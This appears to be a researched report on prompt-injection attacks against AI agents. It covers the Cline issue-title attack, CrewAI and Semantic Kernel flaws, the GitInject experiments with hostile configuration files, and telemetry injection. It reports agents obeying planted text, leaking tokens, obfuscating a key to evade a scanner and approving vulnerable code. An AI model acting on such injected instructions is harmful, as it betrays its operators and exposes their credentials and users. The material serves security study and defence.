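CrewAI is a framework for building groups of agents that work together. In March 2026, the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, listed four vulnerabilities in CrewAI as VU#221883. According to *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), an attacker could combine them through direct or indirect prompt injection if the agent had CrewAI's tool for running Python code.

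| Flaw | What went wrong | What an attacker could do | CrewAI's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2275 | The code tool switched to a weak sandbox when it could not reach Docker | Run code outside the sandbox's limits | Removed the tool |
| CVE-2026-2287 | CrewAI did not properly check that Docker was still running | Run code through the same weak sandbox | Removed the tool |
| CVE-2026-2286 | Search tools did not check web addresses | Fetch content from internal and cloud services | Added address checks |
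| CVE-2026-2285 | A tool that loads data files did not check file paths | Read files on the server | Added path checks |

The last two flaws closely resemble the one in Semantic Kernel. Each tool accepted an argument that an attacker could influence and acted on it without checking it. The argument was a file path or a web address rather than code, but either could lead to stolen credentials.

The two Docker flaws are different because the tool was meant to run code written by the model. CrewAI relied on Docker to run that code in a container, separated from the rest of the machine. Here too, the developers had relied on an incomplete list of forbidden items. The weaker sandbox blocked a list of Python modules that left out `ctypes`, which lets Python call functions written in C.

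CrewAI said its documentation described the switch to the weaker sandbox, but acknowledged that users might expect Docker's isolation to apply throughout. CERT/CC warned in the first version of its note that no complete patch existed. By 20 May, CrewAI had reported fixing all four flaws and had advised developers to run code in separate sandbox products. Developers can still turn off the new path checks with a setting.

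The pattern extends beyond these two frameworks. Yarden Porat, who reported the CrewAI flaws, and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point presented 11 vulnerabilities at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Callahan reports in *Agent Frameworks Fail Security Boundary Test* that they affected six frameworks, including CrewAI, LangChain and Google's Agent Development Kit. Most were of types that security teams have known for decades, according to morphic (2026) in *The Runtime Is the Bug*. Because the researchers set out to find flaws, their results cannot show how common such flaws are in agents generally, but one company's carelessness cannot explain flaws in six frameworks.

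### What a tool list leaves out

The attacker could do whatever the agent's account could do on the machine where it ran. A reviewer who looked only at the hotel finder's tools would probably have thought it harmless, because even under David C's worst-case rule, an attacker in control of a hotel search could seemingly only return a misleading list of hotels.

A second flaw in Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-25592, came from the opposite mistake of giving the model a tool by accident. The framework let agents run Python in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud, away from the machine that ran the agent. A helper function copied files from the sandbox to that machine, and somebody had marked it as a tool for the model, so the model could choose where to save the files.

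According to Microsoft, an attacker could have injected one instruction to make the model create a harmful script inside the sandbox, where it could do little damage, and another to make it copy the script into the Windows Startup folder, so that it would run the next time a user signed in. A related function for uploading files accepted any path on the agent's machine, so an injection could also have moved private keys into the sandbox.

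Microsoft removed the mark from the download function and restricted where the function can save files when a developer's own code calls it. The flaw affected versions of Semantic Kernel's .NET edition before 1.71.0.

An agent can also gain abilities from other programs on the same computer. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an attack on AutoGen Studio, a prototype interface for building agents. An agent with a web browser opened an attacker's page, and a script on the page contacted AutoGen Studio on the same machine. AutoGen Studio accepted the connection without requiring a login because it came from that machine. It then started whatever program the script named.

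The agent's only task in the demonstration was to summarise the page, and opening it was enough to trigger the attack. The developers fixed the problem before they released the affected code as a package, so only people who had built the software from the development version were exposed. But someone listing the agent's tools would have listed a web browser, and could have seen the danger only by knowing what else was running on the computer.

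Approval rules can fail for the same reason. OSV (2026) lists a flaw in an agent's file-search tool. The tool ran without human approval because its developers considered the underlying `find` command safe, but certain arguments make `find` run other programs. CVE-2025-66404 is a similar flaw in a tool for managing computer clusters with the software Kubernetes, which also passed on its arguments without enough checking.

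Microsoft advises treating every tool argument that a model can influence as if an attacker had written it. To do this, a developer has to trace where each argument goes after the model supplies it. For the hotel finder, that means reading the framework code that turns a city's name into a filter, which few people building a hotel search would have had reason to open.

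## The Cline incident: from an issue title to a published package

In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent whose editor extension has about five million installations. The attack probably began with the title of a bug report and then passed through Cline's build pipeline, the automated jobs that test, package and publish software when its code changes.

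### An agent that took requests from anyone

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, a public bug report or request, on most open-source projects. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an automated job to sort and answer new issues. The job ran Claude Code, with the model Claude Opus 4.5, on a temporary machine. Its settings let any GitHub user trigger the agent, which could read and write files, search the web and run shell commands, according to *Clinejection* (2026) by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw.

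The job inserted the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message, with instructions for the agent to install a helper package before using GitHub's commands and then carry on with the issue.

Build pipelines routinely install packages, but a package can contain a script that runs automatically during installation, before the model can inspect the code. The package also appeared to come from Cline's own repository. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that GitHub makes changes saved in anyone's personal copy of a project reachable through the original project's address. Khan tested the issue title on a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude ran the code in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many.

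### How a read-only job could reach the release job

This step alone would have given an attacker little. The job could write to issues but only read the source code, and its only valuable secret was the key to Cline's Anthropic account. The credentials for publishing Cline were in a different job, which released a test version every night.

To save time, the nightly job reused copies of the packages Cline depends on from the build cache, where GitHub keeps files from one job for use in later ones. Jobs running on a project's main branch shared a single cache, and any of them could write to it, even one that wasn't set up to use caching. An attacker who controlled one job could therefore leave altered files for another to run, a technique called cache poisoning.

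GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, and Cline's issue job had no permission to delete one. But when a repository's cache exceeds 10 gigabytes, GitHub deletes the entries that have gone unused the longest. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then store altered files under the names the nightly job would look for. GitHub used to delete the excess once a day. In November 2025 it began doing so immediately, which according to Khan cut the operation to minutes.

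That night, the release job would load the altered files and run them with access to the publishing credentials. These credentials also worked for full releases. The two stores that distribute Cline's editor extension tie a credential to the publisher, not to one product. On npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used the same package for test versions and full releases of its command-line program.

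Read-only permission did not contain the attack because it covered the source code but not the cache. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* describes the cache as lying outside GitHub's permission system for jobs, and reports that an attacker used it in May 2026 against another project, TanStack, starting from a pull request. Khan had already described the weakness in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024). Jobs that ran outsiders' code with read-only access and no secrets looked like false alarms at first, but an attacker could use them to attack other jobs through the cache.

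GitHub closed this path on 26 June 2026. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), jobs that outsiders can trigger can now read the main branch's cache but not write to it. That description fits a job that starts when a stranger opens an issue, so the change would probably have stopped the attack on Cline at this step.

### Unanswered reports and the wrong token

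Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Khan tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, once by messaging Cline's chief executive, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the extension stores. Khan forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old credentials and found no unauthorised releases.

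In *Post-mortem* (2026), Saoud Rizwan of Cline explains that staff had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They had checked their work on a management page that listed no active tokens, but that page did not show the exposed one.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only changes from the previous release were the version number and a script that installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after it appeared.

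The security company StepSecurity flagged the release within 14 minutes. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, explains that earlier versions came from an automated GitHub job and carried a signed record linking them to the source code, while version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account without one. Cline had already adopted the safer automated method, which uses short-lived credentials. But Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, infers from the package's metadata that Cline had never disabled the older method, so a stolen long-lived token still worked.

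### How much harm the package did

Likhith reports about 4,000 downloads of the bad version. Others soon reported this as 4,000 machines, as in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which repeats a headline from another blog. But one machine can download a package repeatedly, and automated jobs download packages too. Plate puts Cline's downloads at 418,545 for the 30 days to 17 February, or roughly 4,600 in an average eight hours. The 4,000 is therefore about what the package normally attracted, and nobody has established how many people ended up with OpenClaw. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations, according to The Hacker News, so some people did.

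Cline considers the impact low because the added software was harmless, the version was available only briefly and the editor extensions were unaffected. The official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), also lists the severity as low. Plate, of the security company Endor Labs, agrees and thinks the attack was closer to a prank.

Likhith was more worried, because OpenClaw can run commands and read a user's files, and its background service keeps running after a restart. But the added script only installed the package and, as Plate points out, did not install or start that service. This makes the lower estimate of the harm more convincing.

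An attacker could have used the same token to publish a version that stole developers' passwords and keys. The credentials for the extension stores could have allowed even more damage, since many users let their extensions update automatically. Cline says it replaced those credentials on 9 February, and its audit found no unauthorised extension releases.

Rizwan judges the original set-up much more harshly than its consequences, calling it "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The comparison assumes that an injection will succeed, which is sensible when designing such a job, and Khan's tests gave no reason to doubt it. Cline has since removed its issue-handling agents and says any future ones will have read-only tools and no shell. It has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens and no longer uses the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials. *GitInject*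 (2026) proposes letting only project members trigger the agent in a similar job, but that would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to answer strangers.

### Whether the title led to the stolen token

Nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. Most retellings treat the injection as the method, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* qualifies this claim with "reportedly", and Rizwan's post-mortem describes only what an attacker could have done through the issue job.

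Good circumstantial evidence supports the injection route. Michael Bargury investigated the case with the help of Claude Code and published the results in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). In a public archive of GitHub activity, Bargury found an issue opened on Cline's real repository on 28 January, 12 days before Khan published. Its title closely resembled the ones Khan had tested, and it pointed to a package that would download and run a script. The account that opened the issue was called "glthub-actions", with an "l" in place of the first "i". About five minutes later, the account's owner closed the issue and changed its title to "user error".

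Khan denies owning the account. Khan's test copy of the repository had been public, so anyone could have read the trial titles from 2 January onwards. Bargury thinks the account's owner copied them from there.

Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way. Khan, who had written a public tool called Cacheract to demonstrate cache poisoning, recognised its trace in the failures. The sender of the anonymous email of 10 February turned out to be right that Cline's npm token still worked.

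The order of these events is consistent with the injection route, and no published account proposes a different one. However, none includes a log showing that Claude ran the command in the hostile title. Khan calls the issue job the most obvious way into the cache but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. The failed nightly jobs suggest that someone tampered with the cache, but they don't show that the attacker got the token that way.

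Cline had already removed the vulnerable job by 17 February, which contradicts a common account, repeated in Snyk's summary, that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. If the thief did use that job, the token was stolen before 9 February and used on the 17th. In that case, Khan's article did not cause the theft, although the public test copy may have helped.

It is less clear who was responsible. Bargury is highly confident that the owner of the "glthub-actions" account carried out both the theft and the unauthorised release, and believes this person was hunting for bugs. The same account had recently attacked a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters, and the software added to Cline was harmless.

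Bargury's working record, the *Claude Code transcript* (2026), is less certain. A draft from the day before publication gives low confidence to the claim that this account published the package, because no direct evidence connects them. An earlier draft left open whether a third person had obtained the token. It also rated it moderately likely that the account was Khan's, which Khan then denied. Although the hostile issue is well documented, the publisher's identity is still a guess, because the New Relic attack offers some evidence about the account's owner but does not connect that person to the npm token.

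### The promptware kill chain

Security teams often describe an intrusion as a kill chain, a series of stages that defenders can try to interrupt. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to attacks that begin with prompt injection. "Promptware" is the paper's term for input that manipulates a model into doing the work of malicious software. The first version (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, 2026) had five stages, and the revised version added reconnaissance and command-and-control stages.

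The revised paper covers 36 incidents and demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026. At least 21 went through four or more stages, and none went through more than five. The Cline incident came too late to be included. The table applies the seven stages to it, on the assumption that the injection led to the theft.

| Stage | Meaning for promptware | In the Cline incident |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the model's input | The issue title entered the prompt |
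| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do what it would normally refuse | Absent |
| Reconnaissance | The model gathers information about its surroundings for the attack | Absent |
| Persistence | Hostile text stays in memory or documents that the model reads again | Absent, though altered files stayed in the cache |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | No public sign of it |
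| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or systems | Present in a broad sense, through the cache |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | Code ran on the job's machine, and a theft and an unauthorised release followed |

The attacker did not need a jailbreak because Claude had no reason to refuse to install a package. Brodt and colleagues note that injection alone may be enough when the text asks for something the model would do anyway. The attacker did escalate privileges in the older sense of the term, from a job with few permissions to one with publishing credentials, but this happened through the cache and had nothing to do with the model's safety training.

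An attacker also needed no reconnaissance, because Cline's job files were public. The attacker could plan every step before opening the issue and use Khan's test titles as an example.

The model's part in the attack ended when it ran the installation command. After that, ordinary code could do the rest, and the nightly job that loaded the altered files did not need a model. Brodt and colleagues observe that running code on a machine can start a new kill chain unrelated to the prompt. In several of their cases, the attacker used the model only to get in, then kept control with conventional malware.

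On this reading, the Cline incident had only two promptware stages, initial access and action on objective, and everything after that was a conventional attack. Only three of the 36 cases in the paper had so few stages. An attack with more stages can do less damage. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), writing in Lawfare, describe a demonstration that also began with a title, that of a calendar invitation. The text stayed in the user's calendar and later led Google's assistant to open Zoom and stream video of the user. That attack had persistence and lateral movement, but it affected one person at a time. An attacker with a stolen publishing token could reach everyone who installed the next version of Cline.

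Schneier and colleagues advise defenders to assume that an injection will succeed and to stop the attack at a later stage. In Cline's case, most of the useful places to stop it were outside the model. A jailbreak detector would not have helped, because the attack used no jailbreak, and clearing the agent's memory would have left the altered files in the cache. Removing the agent's access to the shell would have blocked the installation command, and a release job that ignored the cache would never have loaded the attacker's files. Even after the theft, Cline could have prevented the release by deleting the right token on 9 February.

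## Tests of prompt injection in live build pipelines

Khan tested the attack on Cline's issue job by running the job on a copy of the repository. Jafar Isbarov of Virginia Tech and colleagues have built software that automates this kind of test. *GitInject*, which they published in June 2026 and later revised, creates a new repository on GitHub, installs a company's real agent in it, attacks the agent and then deletes the repository.

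Agents of this kind are common. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* reports that more than 12,000 public workflows use Anthropic's Claude Code Action and more than 1,000 use Google's equivalent for Gemini. A workflow is a file that tells GitHub which automated jobs to run and when. Many of these jobs review code. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) cites an industry figure that one pull request in seven involved an AI review by late 2025.

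### Eleven attacks in throwaway repositories

For each run, GitInject sets up a public repository with a workflow, source code and the secrets the job needs. It submits the attacker's text in a pull request or an issue, which starts the job on GitHub's machines. When the job ends, GitInject checks the result on GitHub, such as whether a public comment now contains the job's access token. No model takes part in this check, so a successful injection cannot corrupt it.

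The researchers tested five workflows built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They left four as the companies published them. They changed the event that starts Google's workflow because GitHub withholds a repository's secrets from ordinary pull-request jobs that start from an outsider's copy of the project. The replacement event makes the secrets available, and Google's documentation for it includes a security warning.

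An agent needs a key to call its model, so a project that wants strangers' work reviewed automatically has to choose at least one permissive setting. Wiz notes that, by default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions start only for people or programs that can already change the repository, though the owner can relax this. The results therefore apply to projects that have opened their agents to outsiders, which may be a small part of the thousands Wiz counted.

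Five of the eleven attacks were meant to steal a credential, four to make a reviewer overlook a security flaw, one to get a list of the owner's private repositories, and one to run up the owner's bill. Not every attack suited every workflow, so the researchers tried 23 cases. Fifteen succeeded with at least one model.

| Aim | Cases tried | Cases that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
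| Corrupt a review | 6 | 5 |
| List private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the bill | 4 | 4 |

One of the thefts relied on a default setting in checkout, GitHub's standard step for copying a project onto the machine that runs a job. GitHub gives each job a token for working with the repository, and checkout saves this token in a settings file inside the project folder. In OpenAI's workflow, a pull request's description included an instruction to read the saved token, and the agent, running GPT-4o mini, posted the live token in a public comment. The token expires when the job ends, so a thief would have to use it quickly.

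The attack that ran up the owner's bill needed hardly any deception. An outsider submits a pull request with a description of 65,536 characters, the longest GitHub allows, and the agent reads it and writes a long answer. Anthropic's software resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so the owner pays for the same text several times. With Claude Opus 4.7, one pull request cost $1.11. A run in which the model refused still cost $0.32.

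### The same text in two places

Coding agents read a configuration file from the project folder before they start work. Claude Code looks for `CLAUDE.md`, Codex for `AGENTS.md` and Gemini CLI for `GEMINI.md`. These files serve the same purpose as the rule files that AIShellJack poisoned. In a review job, the checkout step copies the project as it would look with the pull request merged. If a stranger's pull request adds a `CLAUDE.md`, the agent loads that file as an instruction from its operator.

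Isbarov and colleagues call this configuration-file injection. Their central finding is that the same request usually failed when placed in a pull request's description but succeeded in one of these files. The table leaves out the attack on the owner's bill and the results for Cline's workflow. The GPT models have only two attacks in the middle column because OpenAI's workflow does not handle issues.

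| Model | Successful attacks through pull request or issue text | Successful attacks through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
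| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The cleanest comparison used an instruction to recover the key to the owner's Gemini account. Google's software removes this key from the environment of any command the agent runs, but the program that started the command still has it. The instruction to recover the key from that program failed in all five runs on each of three Gemini models when it was in the pull request's description, but worked every time when it was in `GEMINI.md`.

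Training models to follow an instruction hierarchy helps the attacker here, because the software around the model has already put the attacker's text at a higher level of that hierarchy. A model that ranks its instructions correctly will therefore obey the text. Teaching models to distrust pull request descriptions does not prevent this.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, still resisted both configuration-file attacks. They presumably refused because the requests themselves looked suspicious, since the position of the text gave them no reason to refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the study, followed the instructions in both files. Isbarov and colleagues consider two attacks per model too few to show a trend toward resistance in newer models.

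Five runs per result are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. When an attack fails in all *n* runs, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range in which the true rate lies, has an upper limit of z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96. For five runs, this limit is 43.4%. If the attack instead succeeds in all five, the lower limit is 56.6%. Even a low success rate matters because an attacker can try again. An attack that works 10% of the time would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten pull requests, assuming the attempts are independent.

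The combined results are stronger evidence than the result for any one combination. The tests on GitHub covered 54 combinations of attack, workflow and model, with five runs each. The attack succeeded in all five runs for 23 combinations and failed in all five for the other 31, a total of 155 failed runs. If many of those 31 had true success rates well above zero, some would have given mixed results.

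The researchers also tested whether the results depended on the attacks' exact wording. They had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite two of the attacks in ten ways each, then ran every version once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 versions worked when placed in the configuration file, but none did in the pull request's description.

Finally, the researchers repeated two attacks on Claude Code outside GitHub, using workflows they wrote themselves for GitLab, another code-hosting site, and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both attacks succeeded through `CLAUDE.md` in all five runs on each site. Both failed through the pull request's description in every run on GitLab, as they had on GitHub. On Hugging Face, however, attacks through the description made the agent reveal its token in all five runs and approve the flawed code in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent does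 not separate the description from the operator's instructions, but they did not examine its prompt to check.

### Why simulated tests gave different answers

Most earlier measurements of prompt injection came from benchmarks in which an agent works with simulated tools. Isbarov and colleagues compared their live results with three of these benchmarks.

The most elaborate test environment is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the simulated workplace in which Choi and colleagues measured agent data injection. It has 97 tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and 629 test cases that each pair a task with an attack. Its tools are small programs that read and change a stored inbox, calendar or bank account. After each run, the benchmark checks this data to see whether the attacker's goal was met. In the first tests, attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents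 in less than 25% of cases. More capable models were often easier to attack, because weaker ones tended to fail at the attacker's task even when they tried to carry it out.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests how an agent responds to a single tool result that contains an attack. Its 1,054 cases combine 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions. Each case assumes that the agent has already called the right tool, and supplies a prewritten result. The attack succeeds if the agent's next step is the harmful tool call. For data theft, the agent must then also send the stolen data, which GPT-4 invents, to the attacker. An agent based on GPT-4 failed 24% of the tests, and 47% when the attack began with an emphatic order to ignore earlier instructions.

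ToolEmu tests how agents handle vague requests, using language models to simulate the tools and score the outcome. Debenedetti and colleagues object to using this method to test prompt injection, because an injection that works on the agent could also work on the model that simulates the tools or the one that scores the outcome.

Isbarov and colleagues rewrote ten build-pipeline attacks for three simulators (AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu) and tried them with five models and two user tasks. They could compare 69 of the resulting attack channels across all three simulators and live runs on GitHub. In the live runs, 14 of the 69 succeeded. AgentDojo missed 10 of those 14, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all of them.

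Six of the ten attacks needed something that exists only on a live machine, such as the settings file where checkout saves the token. In a simulation, the deceived model runs the attacker's command, but the simulated shell has no such file and returns nothing. The benchmark then records a failed attack, even though the model made the same mistake as it did on GitHub, where there was a token to steal.

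Simulations can also show an attack succeeding when it would fail in a real pipeline. Two of the ten attacks worked in simulation but could not work on GitHub, one because the sandbox removes the token from the job's environment variables and the other because the job's machine cannot send data to outside addresses.

The researchers found another example among attacks they generated with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It targeted a job that repairs failing tests. A pull request would add a test whose error message listed supposed deployment steps, and the agent would follow them and move the project's official release label to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. The job never started when the researchers used an outsider's account, because the workflow checks a list of pull requests that GitHub leaves empty for contributions from outside copies of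 the repository. Someone building a simulator would have had no reason to include this rule, so a simulated test would have reported a serious vulnerability.

Isbarov and colleagues chose most of the ten attacks because a simulator could not represent them, so the 71.4% figure does not measure how often AgentDojo is wrong in general. They also say that AgentDojo's makers never meant it to model GitHub's machines. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, an extended version, adds a simulated terminal and attacks that run code in it. Someone could place a fake token in that terminal, but they would first have to learn from a real system that the token would be there.

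Analysing workflow files without running them can also flag attack paths that would be hard to exploit, for example because a secret is unavailable or the job fails. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) presents a program that does this kind of analysis, tracing how outsiders' text could reach an agent and its tools. Its developers check reported cases by hand to reduce this problem.

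Quick tests outside a live pipeline are still useful for finding candidate attacks. GitInject itself can draft an attack by rebuilding the agent's prompt on the researcher's own computer and sending it straight to the model, which takes under five seconds. A live run usually takes one to two minutes, so the researchers reserve it for attacks that look promising.

### A corrupted review needs no tool

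In four of the eleven attacks, the attacker only wanted the agent not to report a security flaw. The pull request added a module that protects a website against forged requests by checking a secret token. The module compared the submitted token with the real one using Python's ordinary equality check, which can finish sooner when the two differ early on. An attacker may be able to work out the secret by timing many attempts. A comparison that takes the same time whatever the input would prevent this, and a comment in the code falsely claimed that the module used one.

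The pull request also added a `CLAUDE.md` file that said a separate security team reviewed such comparisons and that the reviewer should not flag them. Claude then wrote that the code handled token comparison appropriately and raised only points unrelated to security. When the researchers submitted the same code without the file, Claude reported the flaw.

Some attacks succeed if a reviewer fails to notice something, which a program cannot determine by checking GitHub. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge the reviews for these attacks and checked every verdict by hand.

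The agent ran no harmful command here and needed no credential. It wrote a review, as its owner wanted, and the harm would come later, when somebody merged the code because the review was favourable. This qualifies the claim that an agent's tools and credentials limit the harm an injection can do. Under David C's worst-case rule, the worst outcome would be a misleading comment, but the rule largely leaves out how far people or other programs rely on what the agent writes. A project may have installed the reviewer so that its maintainers could read less of the code themselves.

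An attacker may not need to give the model an instruction. *When AI Agrees Too Much* describes pull requests that bring back known vulnerabilities but claim to be security improvements or urgent fixes. AI reviewers let such changes pass. *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026) tests reviewers with vulnerabilities from the history of real projects, using false descriptions that range from a claim of routine maintenance to an invented expert assessment. A filter that looks for instructions would miss these descriptions, as it would miss agent data injection.

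Having the AI reviewer ask for corrections may not help either. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) studies an attacker who reads the reviewer's objections and submits a revision that appears to answer them but leaves the code exploitable. The attacker learns from the reviewer's suggested fixes what a convincing correction would look like.

### What each defence costs

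Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against the nine attacks that arrive through a pull request. They also gave the agents five legitimate review tasks, such as checking whether a change had really fixed a vulnerability, to see how much useful work each defence prevented.

| Defence | Honest tasks completed | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Stop checkout from saving the token | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
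| Remove the agent's shell commands | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Delete Markdown files before the review | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| First three defences combined | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| First three plus trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

Stopping checkout from saving the token takes one line in the workflow file and had no downside in these tests. This change prevented three thefts because the token was no longer where the attacker expected it. It did not protect the Gemini key, which is stored elsewhere.

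Removing the shell stopped all the credential thefts in the test, including the theft of the Gemini key, but it also prevented the one legitimate task that needed a shell. The four attacks that corrupted reviews still succeeded because they had not used the shell, and the attack that ran up the owner's bill succeeded too.

Removing the shell may not be enough even to prevent theft. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code Action ran shell commands in a sandbox without access to the owner's keys, but ran its file-reading tool outside that sandbox. In a laboratory test, text disguised as a compliance review got the agent to open a system file that lists a running program's settings, including the key to the owner's Anthropic account. The text also got the model to alter the key slightly, to get past both the model's training and GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets. Anthropic blocked access to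 such files on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported the flaw.

Microsoft had started this research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories. One attempt targeted an agent that could only search files, read them and open pull requests. An issue disguised as a request for diagnostic features led the agent to propose a documentation page with hidden code that would have stolen visitors' login sessions. The proposal could do harm only if a person or another automated job merged it. The repository was a copy of a larger project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice.

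Deleting Markdown files removes `CLAUDE.md` and its counterparts, which use that format, before the agent can load them. Both attacks through the pull request's description still worked, as did the attack on the bill. Deletion also removes any legitimate changes to the project's documentation, which the agent may need to review.

Forbidding the agent to merge code did not stop any of the nine attacks from achieving its original aim, because the agent could still post a stolen token or a misleading review. The restriction does require a person to act on the review before flawed code enters the project, which is useful if that person reads the code.

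Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks, but only because they all came from outsiders. A harmful configuration file that somebody had merged earlier would still take effect. GitHub's option to make a maintainer approve each outsider's job has the same limitation. The agent cannot be misled until the maintainer approves the job, but is then as exposed as before. For projects that want outsiders' work reviewed automatically, Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining the first three defences, which still fail to stop one corrupted review and the attack that runs up the bill.

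The companies have begun to trust fewer files from pull requests. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) describes a change Google made to Gemini CLI in April. Gemini CLI used to trust the project folder automatically in build pipelines, so settings supplied by a stranger could make it run the stranger's code. The owner must now declare the folder trusted first.

Anthropic fixed a similar flaw in Claude Code Action. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), the action enabled every outside tool listed in a pull request's `.mcp.json` file, so an attacker could run code on the job's machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* explains that the action now replaces this file and the `.claude/` settings folder with the versions from the project's own branch before Claude Code starts. None of these notices mentions `GEMINI.md` or `CLAUDE.md`.

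Isbarov and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep a complete list of the files to exclude. During their study, custom commands and tools in other formats, which they did not test, joined the files that could carry instructions. They also argue that the owner's real instructions have to reach the agent through some trusted file, so the feature would not work if the agent trusted none. Anthropic's fix for `.mcp.json` suggests a way around this objection, which is to take all the agent's configuration from the project's own branch. The agent would then still follow the owner's rules but ignore a stranger's until somebody merged them.

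## False error messages that steer an operations agent

Website owners can hardly avoid recording what strangers send them. When a visitor requests a page that does not exist, the web server usually logs the failed address so that staff can find out what went wrong. Cloud companies now sell agents that read such logs to diagnose faults. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed that an outsider can use a failed request to plant a false diagnosis and a harmful repair. In their tests, the agents adopted the harmful repair 90% of the time.

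### What an operations agent does

Engineers call this kind of automation AIOps, short for AI for IT operations. Dario Pasquini, who led the research at RSAC Labs, says in The CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025) that the term dates from 2016, when it mainly meant using machine learning to spot unusual behaviour in a system. Today it mostly means agents that help or replace the engineers on call to restore a website when it fails.

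An operations agent works from telemetry, the records a running system keeps about itself. Logs record single events, such as a failed login. Metrics are measurements over time, such as memory use, and traces follow one request through the many small programs that make up a large application. Monitoring software collects this data and raises an alert when a measurement crosses a limit, for example when a site returns too many errors in a minute.

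Some operations agents start work when an alert fires, some when a user files a ticket, and others check the system on a schedule. After an alert, the agent requests some telemetry, reads it and decides what to look at next. It may also run shell commands, for example to check a firewall rule. It then submits a suspected cause and a remedy. An engineer carries out the remedy, or another agent applies it through a shell.

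Pasquini told The CyberWire that these agents can do what an administrator can, including install software and reroute network traffic. Commercial agents differ in how much they can do. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the tools of its DevOps Agent can't change a customer's resources, except to open tickets and support cases. Microsoft says an agent for its Azure cloud can run anything Azure's command-line tool can. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, customers can choose a review mode, in which a person approves each proposed action, or an autonomous mode, in which the agent acts immediately and reports afterwards.

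### Getting text into a log

An outsider cannot edit a company's logs. To plant text there, the outsider has to trigger a log entry that includes words they chose. Pasquini and colleagues call this telemetry injection.

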